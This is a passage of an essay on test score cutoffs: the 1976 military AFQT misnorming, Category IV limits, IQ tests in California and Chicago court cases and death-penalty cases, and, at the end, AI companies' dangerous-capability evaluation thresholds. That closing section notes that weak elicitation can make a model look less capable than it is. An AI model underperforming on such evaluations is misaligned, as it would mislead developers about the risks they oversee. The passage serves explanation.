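| IIIB | 31 to 49 | Average |
| IV | 10 to 30 | Below average |
| V | 1 to 9 | Ineligible |

Congress barred the induction of Category V men in 1951. Category IV is harder to regulate, because its members may serve but the services prefer other recruits. Angrist (1993), in *The "Misnorming" of the U.S. Military's Entrance Examination*, notes that the military has often changed its standards to suit the supply of recruits. A service that is short of volunteers can recruit more people from Category IV, and Congress eventually limited this practice.

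### Project 100,000

In 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced that the forces would take up to 100,000 men a year who did not meet the existing standards. He presented this as a way to teach men held back by poverty skills they could use in civilian life. The program also supplied soldiers for Vietnam without drafting more students or calling up the reserves. By the end of 1971 it had admitted about 350,000 men, most of them in Category IV and a minority with physical defects that doctors could correct.

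According to a 1990 congressional hearing quoted by the Congressional Research Service, these men "performed less well in the military than their higher-aptitude peers". Fewer completed basic and skill training, more left early, and more got into disciplinary trouble. But around 95% of them finished basic training, only a few percentage points below the rate for other recruits. Thomas Sticht, a psychologist who had worked on army literacy training, thought the project showed that the usual cutoff turned away many men who could have served adequately.

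In the 1980s the psychologists Janice Laurence and Peter Ramsberger examined whether the men themselves had benefited by comparing some of them with men of similar aptitude who had never served. The veterans earned less and were more likely to be unemployed or divorced. This counts against McNamara's promise, but the two groups may have differed before the veterans joined, and only a small minority of the recruits had received the remedial teaching that was supposed to help them.

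### How the 1976 test got its scale

Every new version of the AFQT has different questions, so 38 right answers on one version may show more ability than 38 on another. *Scaling Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB) Form 8AX* (Maier and Grafton, 1981) describes the usual solution, equipercentile equating. Psychologists give the new test and an older one to the same people. Half take the new test first, which balances out the effect of practice. If 40% of the sample get 38 or fewer questions right on the new test, and 40% score at or below the 29th percentile on the old one, a raw score of 38 converts to the 29th percentile.

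The conversion can be no more accurate than the old scores in the sample. Psychologists had linked the first eight versions of the AFQT to the test soldiers took during the war. From 1973 to 1975 each service used its own tests, and in May 1974 the Pentagon decided to return to a common one. Fischl and colleagues, who belonged to the working group that developed it, describe constant pressure to hurry. William Brehm, the assistant secretary in charge, wanted the battery ready by September 1975 and could not understand why a test took so long to develop.

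The Navy objected that nobody would have time to check whether the scores predicted success in its schools. This sound objection concerned the test's validity, not its scale. In July 1975, when the test was already at the printer, the Army asked for easier questions. The Air Force stopped the printing, and staff pasted the substitute questions into the trial booklets.

Norming began in October 1975, with less than three months remaining. About 1,500 people took each version. The reference scores came from an older form of the ASVAB for recruits and from the Army's current entrance test for low-scoring applicants, so that the examining stations would not have to give another test. Nobody linked the results directly to the wartime test.

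Fischl and colleagues do not settle on a single cause of the error. Army researchers suspected that some examiners had allowed too little time on the new test, which would have lowered raw scores and made each one convert to too high a percentile. Coaching on the Army's existing test would have had the same effect by raising the reference scores. The new battery came into use on 1 January 1976.

### The drill instructors' complaint

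CNA's *Solving a Marine Corps Recruiting Mystery* describes how General Robert Barrow, who was in charge of recruit training, took a problem to William Sims, a physicist at CNA (then the Center for Naval Analyses). The test records showed that the latest recruits were the brightest ever, but the general said they were "just slow, really slow".

In April 1976 the working group also noticed that too many recruits were scoring in Categories I and II, and suspected either leaked questions or a faulty scale. In July, Sims and a colleague reported, based on tests of 3,300 Marine recruits, that the scale overstated ability at every level. The services' laboratories disagreed. The Air Force drew up a table that raised the requirements for every category, the Navy thought it went too far, and the Army saw little need for change. They compromised on a table, in use from 1 September, that corrected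 Categories I and II but left the lower half of the scale nearly unchanged. Sims later called it a negotiated position that was "almost certainly incorrect".

The group left the lower half alone because the percentage of recruits in Categories III and IV had either fallen or hardly changed since the old tests. This was weak evidence, because it was only meaningful if the old scores had been right and the same kinds of people were still applying. If weaker applicants were now applying, an inflated scale could have produced similar percentages.

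The services also had a reason to prefer the easier scale, since a harder one would have disqualified recruits they needed. A note of a telephone call in July 1976 lists raw scores "that would probably be acceptable to Army policy maker". The group did not adopt those scores. Louis Ruberton, who represented Army headquarters in the group, later said that the supply of recruits had played no part in the decision.

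Some services acted on their own. The Marine Corps raised one of its own cutoffs in November 1976. The Navy tightened its selection in April 1977 but kept reporting recruits' categories on the faulty scale. That same year Lee Cronbach, who had helped develop the idea of construct validity, criticised the version of the battery used in high schools. His criticism brought Pentagon officials back into the group's work after they had given it no policy guidance for more than a year.

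In his first full study, in 1978, Sims used data that others had collected for different purposes and estimated the error at about 6 percentile points for low scorers. In early 1979 he ran a better study, in which Marine recruits took both the current tests and the AFQT version used in the 1960s. According to CNA, the error for low scorers in this study was 15 to 17 points.

Sims recalled that the group found no obvious flaw in the new study but thought the correction was so large that others should replicate it first. The Army Research Institute tested about 5,000 applicants on the original forms, and the Educational Testing Service tested high-school students, who were unlikely to have seen the questions. Caution about one study was reasonable, but the services meanwhile kept admitting recruits using a table that the group had good reason to distrust.

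The Pentagon told Congress about the problem in February 1980, and by spring the studies had confirmed a serious error. On 1 October, more than four years after Sims's first warning, the services introduced new versions of the test with a correct scale. Sims had also found that some recruiters were coaching applicants, and he devised a way to identify them.

### One score on two tables

The AFQT part of the 1976 battery had 70 questions. *Performance of Navy Service Members Erroneously Enlisted*, by naval officer Boyer (1981), lists the original and corrected percentiles for every raw score.

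| Right answers | Original percentile | Corrected percentile | Original category | Corrected category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 30 | 17 | IV | IV |
| 32 | 33 | 18 | IIIB | IV |
| 38 | 48 | 29 | IIIB | IV |
| 41 | 58 | 35 | IIIA | IIIB |

A man who answered 38 questions correctly was at the 48th percentile in the original table, close to the middle of the wartime forces, but at the 29th in the corrected table, which placed him in Category IV. Men without a high-school diploma needed a percentile of at least 31, so if he had no diploma, he qualified under the original table but would not have qualified under the corrected one. In effect, the error had lowered the cutoff for men without diplomas from 39 correct answers to 32. The September 1976 revision made only minor changes in this range.

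The error did not change anyone's rank. A man with 38 right answers still scored above a man with 37, so the test could be as reliable as before and predict success in training just as well. An ordinary study of reliability or prediction would not have revealed the error, so researchers had to compare the scores with those from an older test to find it.

The scoring error had a large effect on recruitment. Maier and Grafton report that the Pentagon had put about 6% of recruits in Category IV, when the true figure was about 30%. CNA estimates that the services took in about 360,000 people whose scores should have made them ineligible. Angrist cites an estimate that 25.6% of the men who enlisted between 1976 and 1980, and 41% of the Black men, would not have qualified on a correct scale.

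The correction therefore disqualified many people who could have joined a year earlier. Angrist linked applicants' records to recruits' records and estimated how disqualification affected enlistment. The military lost about 477 recruits for every 1,000 white applicants it disqualified. The loss was about 575 per 1,000 for nonwhite applicants, because they were more likely to enlist if they qualified.

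### How the wrongly admitted men performed

Researchers usually can't learn how people excluded by a cutoff would have performed. The norming error let in some men who should have been excluded, and Boyer used it as a "natural experiment". He followed 12,781 men who joined the Navy between July and September 1977, including 1,581 who would not have qualified on corrected scores.

| Education and corrected eligibility | Men | Still serving in July 1980 | Completed a Navy job school |
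|---|---|---|---|
| High-school graduate, eligible | 7,371 | 79% | 57% |
| High-school graduate, ineligible | 390 | 75% | 19% |
| Not a graduate, eligible | 2,771 | 55% | 29% |
| Not a graduate, ineligible | 1,144 | 51% | 14% |

The ineligible men did worse on both measures and received fewer promotions. Boyer concluded that the Navy should not lower its standards as long as it could find enough recruits. But the largest differences, in the last column, are hard to interpret because the percentages include men who never attended a job school, and the Navy chose who attended partly by their scores on the same battery. Low scorers would have completed fewer courses even if equally able to pass them.

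Whether men stayed in the Navy is a fairer comparison. Among men with the same schooling, those with eligible test scores were only 4 percentage points more likely to stay, while a diploma made a difference of 24 points.

In Boyer's results, only 89 of the ineligible men stayed, completed a job school and reached the expected rank. Oddly, 26 of them came from the 87 men in Category V, the lowest scorers. Boyer warned that the group was small. The original and corrected tables also barely differ at that end of the scale, so some of these men may have had the wrong raw score on file.

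Clifford Alexander, the Army secretary until early 1981, maintained that AFQT scores were unrelated to job performance. Most other authorities disagreed, but Boyer pointed out that the military had no accepted, practical way to measure how well people did their jobs. Promotion, training and length of service were substitutes, but each also depended on things other than job performance.

### The Job Performance Measurement Project

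All four services spent much of the 1980s on a project to measure job performance directly, with advice from a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. Researchers asked thousands of service members to carry out tasks from their own jobs while a trained observer scored each step. An infantryman, for example, might have to clear a jammed rifle or dress a wound.

AFQT scores correlated with these hands-on results at about 0.4 on average, though the figure varied considerably between jobs. This average was corrected for the services having already turned away the lowest scorers. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.4 means that about 36% of people at the 20th percentile on the test would perform better than average, compared with 54% at the 60th. Alexander was therefore wrong that the scores showed nothing about performance, but a cutoff would still exclude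 many people who could do the job well.

The Army's part of the work, Project A, measured several kinds of performance separately. In nine jobs, the battery's cognitive tests correlated 0.63 with technical proficiency, which researchers measured partly through written tests of job knowledge. The correlation was only 0.31 with effort and leadership and 0.16 with personal discipline. Personality questionnaires predicted discipline about twice as well as the cognitive tests did. This helps to explain why Boyer found that test scores were so weakly related to who stayed in the Navy. The services are still looking for better predictors. *Move over, ASVAB?* (Seck, 2026) quotes the Marine Corps' senior enlisted leader, Carlos Ruiz, as denying that the test score is the only indicator of success.

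In the 1990s the Pentagon used the project's results in a model that weighed the cost of recruiting able people against their expected performance. The Pentagon took the performance of the recruits of 1990, around the time of the Gulf War, as its standard. It adopted targets of 60% of recruits scoring at or above the 50th percentile and 90% having a high-school diploma. Correlations can't determine where a cutoff should be, because choosing the standard requires a judgment about how good a force the country should pay for.

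### Limits on Category IV

Congress acted before most of these results were available. After the Pentagon disclosed the norming error, Congress limited Category IV to 20% of recruits and required those recruits to have a diploma. Pentagon policy later lowered the limit to 4%. Recruiting improved so much that this limit was easy to meet. CNA reports that Category IV fell from 33% of recruits in fiscal year 1979 to 1% or less in 1991 and stayed at that level until at least 2001.

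Congress later wrote the 4% limit into law, where it appears in the U.S. Code's *Limitation on enlistment and induction of persons* (2024). The defense secretary can raise a service's limit to as much as 20% but must notify Congress within 30 days. In December 2023 Congress added a requirement that any service whose Category IV share exceeds 10% send all its Category IV recruits to a preparatory course. Since 2024 the service has also had to report the results to Congress.

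### Scores earned after enlistment

By then the Army and Navy already had such courses. The Army missed its recruiting targets in 2022 and 2023, and in July 2022 it began giving people with low scores up to 90 days of teaching before basic training. They could retake the test up to three times, and those who reached the 31st percentile moved on to basic training. The Navy opened a three-week version in January 2024. Both services then subtracted successful graduates from their Category IV totals.

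The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Army's Future Soldier Preparatory Course* (May 2025) objected that the law counts people by their scores when they enlist, and that these recruits had enlisted before taking the course. By that method, the Army's Category IV share for 2024 was over 10%. The review gave no exact figure but concluded that the Army had avoided the oversight the law required.

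The DoD Office of Inspector General published the Navy's numbers in December in *The DoD's Calculation and Reporting of Future Servicemember Preparatory Course Graduates* (2025). Of the 24,388 people who had enlisted in the Navy that fiscal year by 31 March 2025, 2,763 were in Category IV based on their first test scores.

| | Category IV share |
|---|---|
| Navy, counting scores earned after the course | 7.2% |
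| Navy, counting scores at enlistment | 11.3% |
| Limit without the defense secretary's approval | 4% |
| Level above which a course becomes compulsory | 10% |

The Navy's method removed about 1,000 people from the count. This kept its share below 10%, but it was still above 4%, and the Navy had not asked for approval. By the end of June the Army was also over 4%. Both services were waiting to see how many recruits would graduate before settling their final numbers.

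The Army replied that it was following Pentagon guidance. Defending that guidance, the official acting as assistant secretary of defense for manpower argued that the Inspector General had confused a recruit's original enlistment with the recruit's original score, and that the law neither requires the services to count the first score nor forbids a retest. He added that counting graduates as Category IV would undermine the purpose of the courses. The Inspector General answered that the application process ends when a recruit signs the contract, so a later score cannot count towards eligibility. By this reading, a service could use the new scores only if it had already exceeded 10% and was running the compulsory course and reporting to Congress.

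Congress settled the legal question in the services' favour a week later. A law of 18 December 2025 lets them leave out graduates who reach Category III in the fiscal year they enlist. A Senate committee had wanted to require the Pentagon to track and report both scores, but that did not become law. The change makes long-term comparisons harder, because a Category IV share of 4% can now include fewer people who arrived with low scores than it did before the courses began.

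### Whether the gains show learning

The courses teach real skills. Navy recruits study mathematics, vocabulary and reading, but they also take practice tests, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Navy's Future Sailor Preparatory Course* (2025). A rise from the 21st percentile to the 31st is a gain of about 0.3 of a standard deviation, or nearly 5 points on an IQ scale. English children in the 1950s gained about as much from a single practice test.

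People who can take the test repeatedly are also more likely to pass by chance. Suppose the test has a reliability of 0.95 and a recruit's ability stays at the 25th percentile. If errors on each attempt are independent, the recruit has about a 21% chance of reaching the 31st percentile on one retest, and about a 51% chance of reaching it at least once in three. Around 92% of the Army's academic students graduated, more than chance alone would explain in this example, but some of them probably passed without learning much.

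The Army's testing rules added to the doubt. The Army let trainees retest after as little as seven days, although its own policy required a six-month wait. Applicants at the ordinary testing stations must take a confirmation test if they gain 20 points or more, but the Army did not require this of its trainees. Until February 2024 it used only one version of the retest. Pentagon officials worried that trainees repeating the course might tell newcomers about the test. Some drill sergeants both led study sessions and supervised the test.

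The Inspector General also met trainees who could barely speak English. Some may have known more arithmetic than their first scores showed. If so, a higher score after more practice in English would be more accurate. A pass mark alone does not show whether a trainee did better because their English improved or because they had become familiar with the questions.

Results after the course are mixed so far. In the Army, 15.3% of recruits who had attended only the academic course dropped out of basic training, compared with 11.3% of those who had attended no course. In the Navy, 0.7% of academic-course graduates failed to complete basic training, compared with 10% of other recruits. But another 10.6% of the graduates left within the next six months, compared with 0.6% of the others, so by then the two groups had lost similar shares.

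These figures do not show whether graduates learned the underlying skills or only got better at taking the test, because people leave the military for many reasons besides a lack of ability. A better check would compare graduates with other recruits who reached the same score without a course. If the gains are real, the two groups should do their jobs about equally well. The Congressional Research Service found no study of graduates' job performance.

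The Army is keeping its Future Soldier Prep Course. Lieutenant General Johnny Davis says participants continue to improve radically (Seck, 2026, *Army's Future Soldier Prep Course here to stay amid recruiting boom*). The Army Research Institute, which helped confirm the norming error in 1979, is now studying how many graduates leave before their first enlistment ends.

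## IQ tests in American courts, 1971 to 2026

Congress and the Pentagon set the military's cutoffs, and a rejected applicant could do little about them, but parents and prisoners could challenge the use of IQ tests in court. From the 1970s, American judges had to decide whether the tests were fit to place Black children in special classes. After 2002, they also had to decide whether a score in the low seventies could exempt a prisoner from execution.

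### Special classes in California

California put children with supposedly mild intellectual disability in classes for the "educable mentally retarded", or EMR. Teachers there emphasized social adjustment and practical skills over reading and arithmetic. Children usually entered at ages eight to ten, and in Riverside fewer than one in five ever returned to an ordinary class.

In November 1971 a boy known as Larry P. and other Black pupils in San Francisco sued city and state education officials. Federal judge Robert Peckham soon barred the city from placing Black children in classes for the "educable mentally retarded" (EMR) mainly by IQ score if the result was racial imbalance in those classes. He extended restrictions to the whole state in 1974, and California then suspended IQ testing for EMR placement of children of every race.

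Peckham (1979) gave the final judgment in *Larry P. v. Riles* after a trial that filled more than 10,000 pages of transcript. The EMR classes peaked in 1968–69 at about 58,000 children, of whom about 27% were Black, compared with 9% of all pupils. In 1970 the state lowered the maximum score for placement to about 70, from between 75 and 85 depending on the district, and ordered schools to retest everyone in the classes. Enrolment fell to 19,289 by 1976–77, but 25% of the children in the classes were still Black, compared with 10% of all pupils.

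A statistician testified that even if mild disability were 50% more common among Black children, a colour-blind system would produce such a difference less than one time in 100,000. This ruled out chance, but not unequal schooling or teachers' decisions about which children to refer. The state had also chosen its tests carelessly. In the summer of 1969, an official with no expertise in testing drew up the list of approved tests in little more than a month, mainly by counting which ones school districts already used.

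### The evidence on bias

The expert witnesses agreed on more than Peckham had expected. Robert Thorndike, who testified for the state, said psychologists had "no conceivable way of directly measuring native ability". All but one of the state's other experts accepted this. The witnesses disagreed mainly about why Black children aged six to ten averaged 88 on a leading test, the revised Wechsler scale for children, while white children averaged 103. With a cutoff of 70, about 2% of all children but 15% of Black children would qualify for an EMR class.

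Peckham rejected a genetic explanation, which the state had declined to defend, for the racial gap in scores. He also found that poverty could not fully explain the gap, because it remained between Black and white children of similar social status. He attributed the gap to cultural bias in the tests. Publishers had developed the tests on white children, and when they later added Black children to the norming samples, they hardly changed the questions. They had removed score differences between boys and girls but had never tried to remove those between races. In a study of 4,000 children, the racial gap was about 12 points in vocabulary but only 2 in a number-coding task.

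He also cited a question about what a child should do if a smaller child starts a fight. Black children of six and seven gave the wrong answer, to hit back, more than twice as often as white children.

Some of this reasoning was weak because Peckham assumed that an unbiased test of ability would give different groups the same pattern of scores. A sound arithmetic test will show a gap in average scores if one group has had worse teaching, so a gap does not prove that the test is flawed.

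The years without IQ tests were a partial check on whether the tests had caused the imbalance. In the twenty districts where most Black pupils lived, the Black share of new EMR placements fell only from 50% to 46%. Peckham admitted that the figures were inconclusive but thought they supported his view. The small drop suggests that the tests were at most a small part of the cause, unless schools had found other ways to reach the same decisions.

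### Validation for a particular use

Peckham had a better argument about what the state needed to prove. Federal regulations required schools to use tests "validated for the specific purpose for which they are used". The state argued that IQ scores predicted school performance. Peckham answered that an employer may reject applicants if a test predicts they will work badly, but a school has to teach children who are likely to struggle. Children in a class that neglects reading will also fall behind in reading, so their later failure cannot show that the placement was right. Brian Simon had made much the same objection to English secondary modern schools.

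The state therefore had to show that a low score identified Black children who could not benefit from ordinary lessons even with extra help. It had no such evidence. It had offered some support for a prediction made from the scores, but almost none for the decision based on that prediction.

Peckham also found that the predictions were worse for Black children. In one study, Wechsler scores correlated 0.14 with grades for 201 Black children and 0.25 for 430 white children. With samples that small, the difference could easily be due to chance. Data from Riverside showed a larger difference, 0.20 against 0.46. Thorndike suggested that the correlations were lower for Black children partly because their scores were less spread out. None of these correlations was high enough to justify moving a child to a separate class for years.

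Peckham barred schools from using standardised intelligence tests to place Black children in EMR classes without the court's approval. To get approval, the state would have to hold public hearings and report evidence of the tests' validity separately for Black and white children. Schools had to reassess every Black child already in the classes, and districts with large imbalances had three years to reduce them. He said his ruling was not "a final judgment on the scientific validity of intelligence tests".

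### The opposite ruling in Chicago

Nine months later another federal judge reached the opposite conclusion. In *Parents in Action on Special Ed. (PASE) v. Hannon*, Grady (1980) considered whether the Stanford-Binet and two versions of the Wechsler scale were culturally biased against Black children in Chicago. About 62% of the city's pupils were Black, but 82% of those in its classes for the "educable mentally handicapped" were. The parents of two Black girls said that biased tests had led schools to misdiagnose their daughters.

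Judge John Grady found the experts on both sides unconvincing, so he went through every test question himself. He printed the questions in his opinion with the accepted answers and decided which ones were unfair. He objected to one question on the Stanford-Binet and eight on the Wechsler scales. He thought these were too few to put many children in the wrong class, especially as psychologists also considered other evidence. He found that poverty explained the score gap better than bias in the questions did.

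The two judges expected proof from different sides. Peckham required the state to show that the tests were valid for placing Black children, and it could not. Grady wanted the parents to prove that the tests were biased, and complained that they had not produced the children's original answer sheets. Publishers had done little research on how Black and white children answered each question, so whichever side had to prove its case was likely to lose. Peckham imposed a ban and years of monitoring, while Grady ordered no remedy.

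Reading the questions is also a poor way to find bias, because a question can look unfair and still be no harder for one group relative to the rest of the test. In 1979 the researcher Frank Miele reported that the question about fighting was slightly easier for Black children than for white children, relative to other questions. Peckham compared failure rates, but a group with lower scores will miss most questions more often, whether or not the questions are biased. Psychologists now usually compare how children with the same total score do on each question. This method cannot detect a disadvantage that affects every question equally, such as distrust of the examiner.

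No higher court resolved the conflict. Chicago's school board agreed in a settlement to stop using IQ tests for these placements. In California, an appeals court upheld Peckham's ruling under federal statutes in 1984 but overturned his finding that the state had intended to discriminate. Donald Bersoff, a lawyer and psychologist, told Education Week that the Supreme Court might review the issue later in the decade, but it never did.

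### California's restrictions since 1986

In 1986 Peckham extended the ban to all Black children whom schools referred for special education, except candidates for gifted programmes. Some Black parents then sued for access to the tests, which other families could use to find out whether a child had a learning disability. Walsh (1992), in *Parents May Seek I.Q. Tests of Black Students in California*, reported that Peckham had lifted the 1986 order. His original 1979 ban remained. The state education department still told schools in 1992 and 1997 to follow the wider 1986 ban, according to the *Larry P. v. Riles* article on Kris Yotam's wiki.

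The department's current guidance, *Special Education Assessment of African American Students* (Calomese, 2022), is more limited. The injunction is still in force, but the EMR category no longer exists, and the court has never decided what would count as its equivalent. The state has never applied for approval of a test. Districts need not use an IQ test to diagnose a learning disability, and the guidance no longer directly forbids one for that purpose. Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, warns that some districts misread the ruling and fail to give Black children the cognitive assessments they need. Schools can therefore miss real disabilities because of a rule meant to prevent wrong diagnoses.

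### Atkins and the cutoff of 70

Until 2002 a jury could treat intellectual disability as a reason for mercy but could still impose a death sentence. That year, in *Atkins v. Virginia*, the Supreme Court ruled that executing intellectually disabled people is cruel and unusual punishment. One psychologist had put Daryl Atkins's IQ at 59, while another had judged his intelligence to be at least average.

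The Court left the states to define the condition. According to the opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), most definitions have three parts: significantly below-average intellectual functioning, serious difficulty with everyday skills (called adaptive deficits), and onset before age 18. Clinicians had long interpreted the first part as an IQ about two standard deviations below average, or about 70, and *Atkins* cited a clinical description that used about the same limit. Alabama's highest court adopted "an IQ of 70 or below" in 2002 and required prisoners to show that they more likely than not met all three parts of the definition.

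Terman had conceded in 1916 that intelligence has no natural dividing line, and clinicians used a conventional cutoff score alongside other evidence. But that cutoff now legally determined whether a defendant could be executed.

Florida applied the IQ cutoff of 70 especially strictly. Freddie Lee Hall had seven valid scores between 71 and 80, and because none was 70 or lower, the state's courts refused to consider other evidence of disability. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014) the Supreme Court rejected this approach 5–4. The majority held that Florida had treated a score as final when experts would not, and had ignored the standard error of measurement that the test's designers report. If the error range around a score reaches 70, a court may not reject a claim of disability because of that score alone. In *Moore v. Texas* (2017) the Court added that judges may not discard the lower part of the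 range by speculating that a prisoner was depressed or made little effort.

### The Flynn effect

The standard error does not cover problems with a test's norms. In 1984 James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, showed that Americans had gained nearly 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978, or about 0.3 points a year. Each generation answered more questions correctly than the previous one, but regular renorming hid the rise because publishers reset the average to 100 each time.

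Old norms therefore inflate scores. Suppose a man scores 74 on a test normed 15 years earlier. If raw scores have risen at Flynn's rate, the average person now scores about 104.5 on those norms, and the man would score about 69.5 on current ones. The same answers would put him above the cutoff on the old norms and below it on the current ones. The armed forces' faulty scale of 1976 had a similar effect.

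The effect has changed which children are classified as intellectually disabled. Tomoe Kanaya, Matthew Scullin and Stephen Ceci reported in 2003 that schoolchildren near the cutoff for intellectual disability scored an average of 5.6 points lower when psychologists retested them on a newly normed version of an IQ test. They were also more likely to qualify as disabled than similar children who retook the old version.

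Courts disagree about whether to correct scores for this. Kentucky's highest court refused to adjust them in 2005, but a federal appeals court accepted adjusted scores in an Alabama case in 2010. One fair objection to a correction is that 0.3 points a year is an average and may not hold for every test, decade or level of ability. But leaving scores uncorrected treats the rate as zero, which is further from the evidence for American tests of the last century.

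### Joseph Smith's five scores

An Alabama jury convicted Joseph Clifton Smith of beating a man to death during a robbery in 1997. He had scored 75 and 74 on IQ tests at school and 72 before his sentencing. After *Hall*, he scored 78 on a test given by his own expert and 74 on one given by the state's.

The district court called it a close case. It found that the scores did not rule out disability, considered Smith's difficulties at school and in daily life, and concluded in 2021 that he was disabled. The appeals court agreed. In 2024 the Supreme Court asked whether the appeals court had relied only on the lower end of the error range around the lowest score. The appeals court replied that it had considered all the evidence together. The justices then agreed to decide how courts should consider multiple IQ scores.

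Alabama suggested various ways to combine Smith's IQ scores. The table applies these methods and the lower-end approach to his scores. It assumes a standard error of 3 points for every test, the figure reported for the test on which he scored 72.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Lower end of the lowest score's range (one standard error) | 69 |
| Composite score, if the tests correlate at 0.85 | about 73 |
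| Median | 74 |
| Average | 74.6 |
| Overlap of the five 95% ranges | about 72 to 78 |
| Highest score | 78 |

Smith's composite is lower than his average because scoring this low on five tests is rarer than scoring this low on one. Many people who score 74 once do better on another test. A composite compares a person's combined result with everyone else's combined results, which are less spread out than scores on a single test. With five tests that correlate at 0.85, the spread shrinks to √((1 + 4 × 0.85) ÷ 5), or 0.94 of its usual size. Smith's average is 25.4 points below 100, and 25.4 ÷ 0.94 is about 27, so his composite is about 73.

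All these methods except the first put Smith's IQ above 70. The first is also the hardest to defend as an estimate, because a person's long-run average score is more likely to be near the middle of an error range than at its end.

### When more scores give more certainty

Averaging several scores makes the error smaller only to the extent that the individual errors are independent. If they are, a low score caused by a bad night's sleep tends to cancel out a high one caused by lucky guesses. If every test has the same fault, nothing cancels. For *k* tests with the same standard error, the general formula is:

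standard error of the average = standard error of one test × √((1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k)

Here *r* is the correlation between the errors on any two tests. When *r* is 0, five tests reduce the standard error from 3 points to 3 ÷ √5, or 1.3. When *r* is 1, they do not reduce it at all. For Smith's average of 74.6, the results are:

| Correlation between errors | Standard error | 95% range | Chance that the error-free score is 70 or lower |
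|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 72.0 to 77.2 | 0.03% |
| 0.25 | 1.9 | 70.9 to 78.3 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 70.0 to 79.2 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 68.7 to 80.5 | 6.3% |

The figures in the last column rest on the assumptions that errors follow a bell curve and that, before the testing, nobody had reason to favour one value over another. The chance rises about two-hundredfold from the first row to the last, but only to 6.3%, far below the "more likely than not" that Alabama requires. On the scores alone, Smith probably did not meet the cutoff.

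That conclusion could still be wrong if all five scores were too high for the same reason. If the norms were 15 years old each time, they would have added about 4.5 points to every score, and Smith's corrected average would be about 70. None of the opinions in his case discusses the Flynn effect. The Supreme Court had made the general point in *Hall* that a flawed test, or one that examiners repeatedly give badly, can produce the same wrong score each time.

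### The dismissal of 21 May 2026

The Court dismissed the case by five votes to four without answering the question. Its unsigned, one-sentence decision leaves the ruling in Smith's favour in place, so Alabama cannot execute him. Only two of the five justices in the majority, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, explained their votes.

Sotomayor argued in her U.S. Supreme Court concurrence that the case was a poor one for choosing a method. Both sides agreed that the Constitution does not prescribe one. Alabama had not asked the lower courts to combine the scores, and none of the three experts at the hearing, including the state's own, had done so. They had all considered the scores together with other evidence, as clinicians do. She counted only 43 cases with several scores in the twelve years since *Hall* and found no disagreement among the lower courts about how to handle them.

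Samuel Alito wrote the main dissent. Clarence Thomas joined all of it, and John Roberts and Neil Gorsuch joined all but its criticism of how the lower courts had analysed Smith's scores. Alito thought courts could use any reasonable method, including a composite, a median, or an expert's judgment of where the scores cluster. If the result was above 70, he thought, a court could reject the claim without considering anything else. He warned that without such a rule, a prisoner's life would depend on which expert a judge believed. The district court had admitted that Smith's case largely depended on that.

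Both opinions included doubtful statistics. Alito relied on literature that gives more weight to higher scores, because anxiety, fatigue or faking can lower a score while there is "no reason why" a test would overestimate intelligence. But practice, old norms and an examiner's accidental help can raise scores. Sotomayor cited a professional association's claim that Smith's true score was probably even further below 100 than his test scores because of regression to the mean. Regression to the mean normally implies that a very low score is partly bad luck and that the person's long-run average is somewhat closer to 100. The association's conclusion is easier to defend for a composite of the scores, which does come out lower than their average.

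Better statistics would not have ended the disagreement. If the legal question is whether Smith's IQ is 70 or lower, Alito was right that trouble with shopping or keeping a bank account cannot show where in an error range his IQ lies. But such evidence is relevant if the question is whether Smith has an intellectual disability, because the score is then one sign among several. Sotomayor quoted the Court's description of the disability in *Hall* as "a condition, not a number". Alito replied that the Court had also accepted a cutoff of 70 in *Hall*, as long as courts allow for measurement error. Both were right about *Hall*, which is partly why lower courts have found it difficult to apply.

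In a separate dissent, Thomas called for the Court to overrule *Atkins*, arguing that the Eighth Amendment forbids cruel methods of punishment and does not exempt classes of offenders. The common law, he wrote, had protected only people with far more severe disabilities, typically with an IQ of around 25, whereas Smith could read at the level of a 16-year-old. No other justice joined that call, but the federal government had asked the Court to overrule *Hall* and *Moore*.

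## How AI evaluations became thresholds, 2023 to 2026

American courts attached legal consequences to IQ scores long after psychologists had designed the tests. AI companies, by contrast, have mostly described a dangerous ability first, then looked for tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, to show whether a model has it. Since 2023 the leading developers have published policies that link these abilities to safeguards, and newer laws in Europe and the United States require them to have such policies. A worrying result can now lead a company to tighten security, limit who may use a model, or stop training it.

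### The first policies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. It defined "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without the safeguards for its level. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, later compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that eight of the policies included conditions for halting development.

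Anthropic's first policy was unusually exact about testing. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it required testers to use 1% of a model's computing budget for elicitation, the prompting, tools and effort that draw out a system's full ability. It also required a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give a warning well before a larger model became dangerous. Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise buffer.

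Anthropic had also found the rules hard to follow. Its page on the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026) lists the lapses it admitted that month. One round of tests was three days late. Some tests omitted basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Without these techniques, a model can look weaker than it is. Anthropic thought the risk had been minimal and made the policy more flexible. The flexibility was reasonable for tests that soon went out of date, but it made it harder for outsiders to check whether the company was keeping its promises.

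The consequences of crossing a threshold changed too. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model that was far enough below every threshold, or one that had crossed a threshold if the required safeguards were ready. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to meet those recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong case that the model is safe.

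### The thresholds at three companies

The table compares Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). "Misaligned" systems pursue goals their developers did not intend.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | July 2026 | April 2025 | April 2026 |
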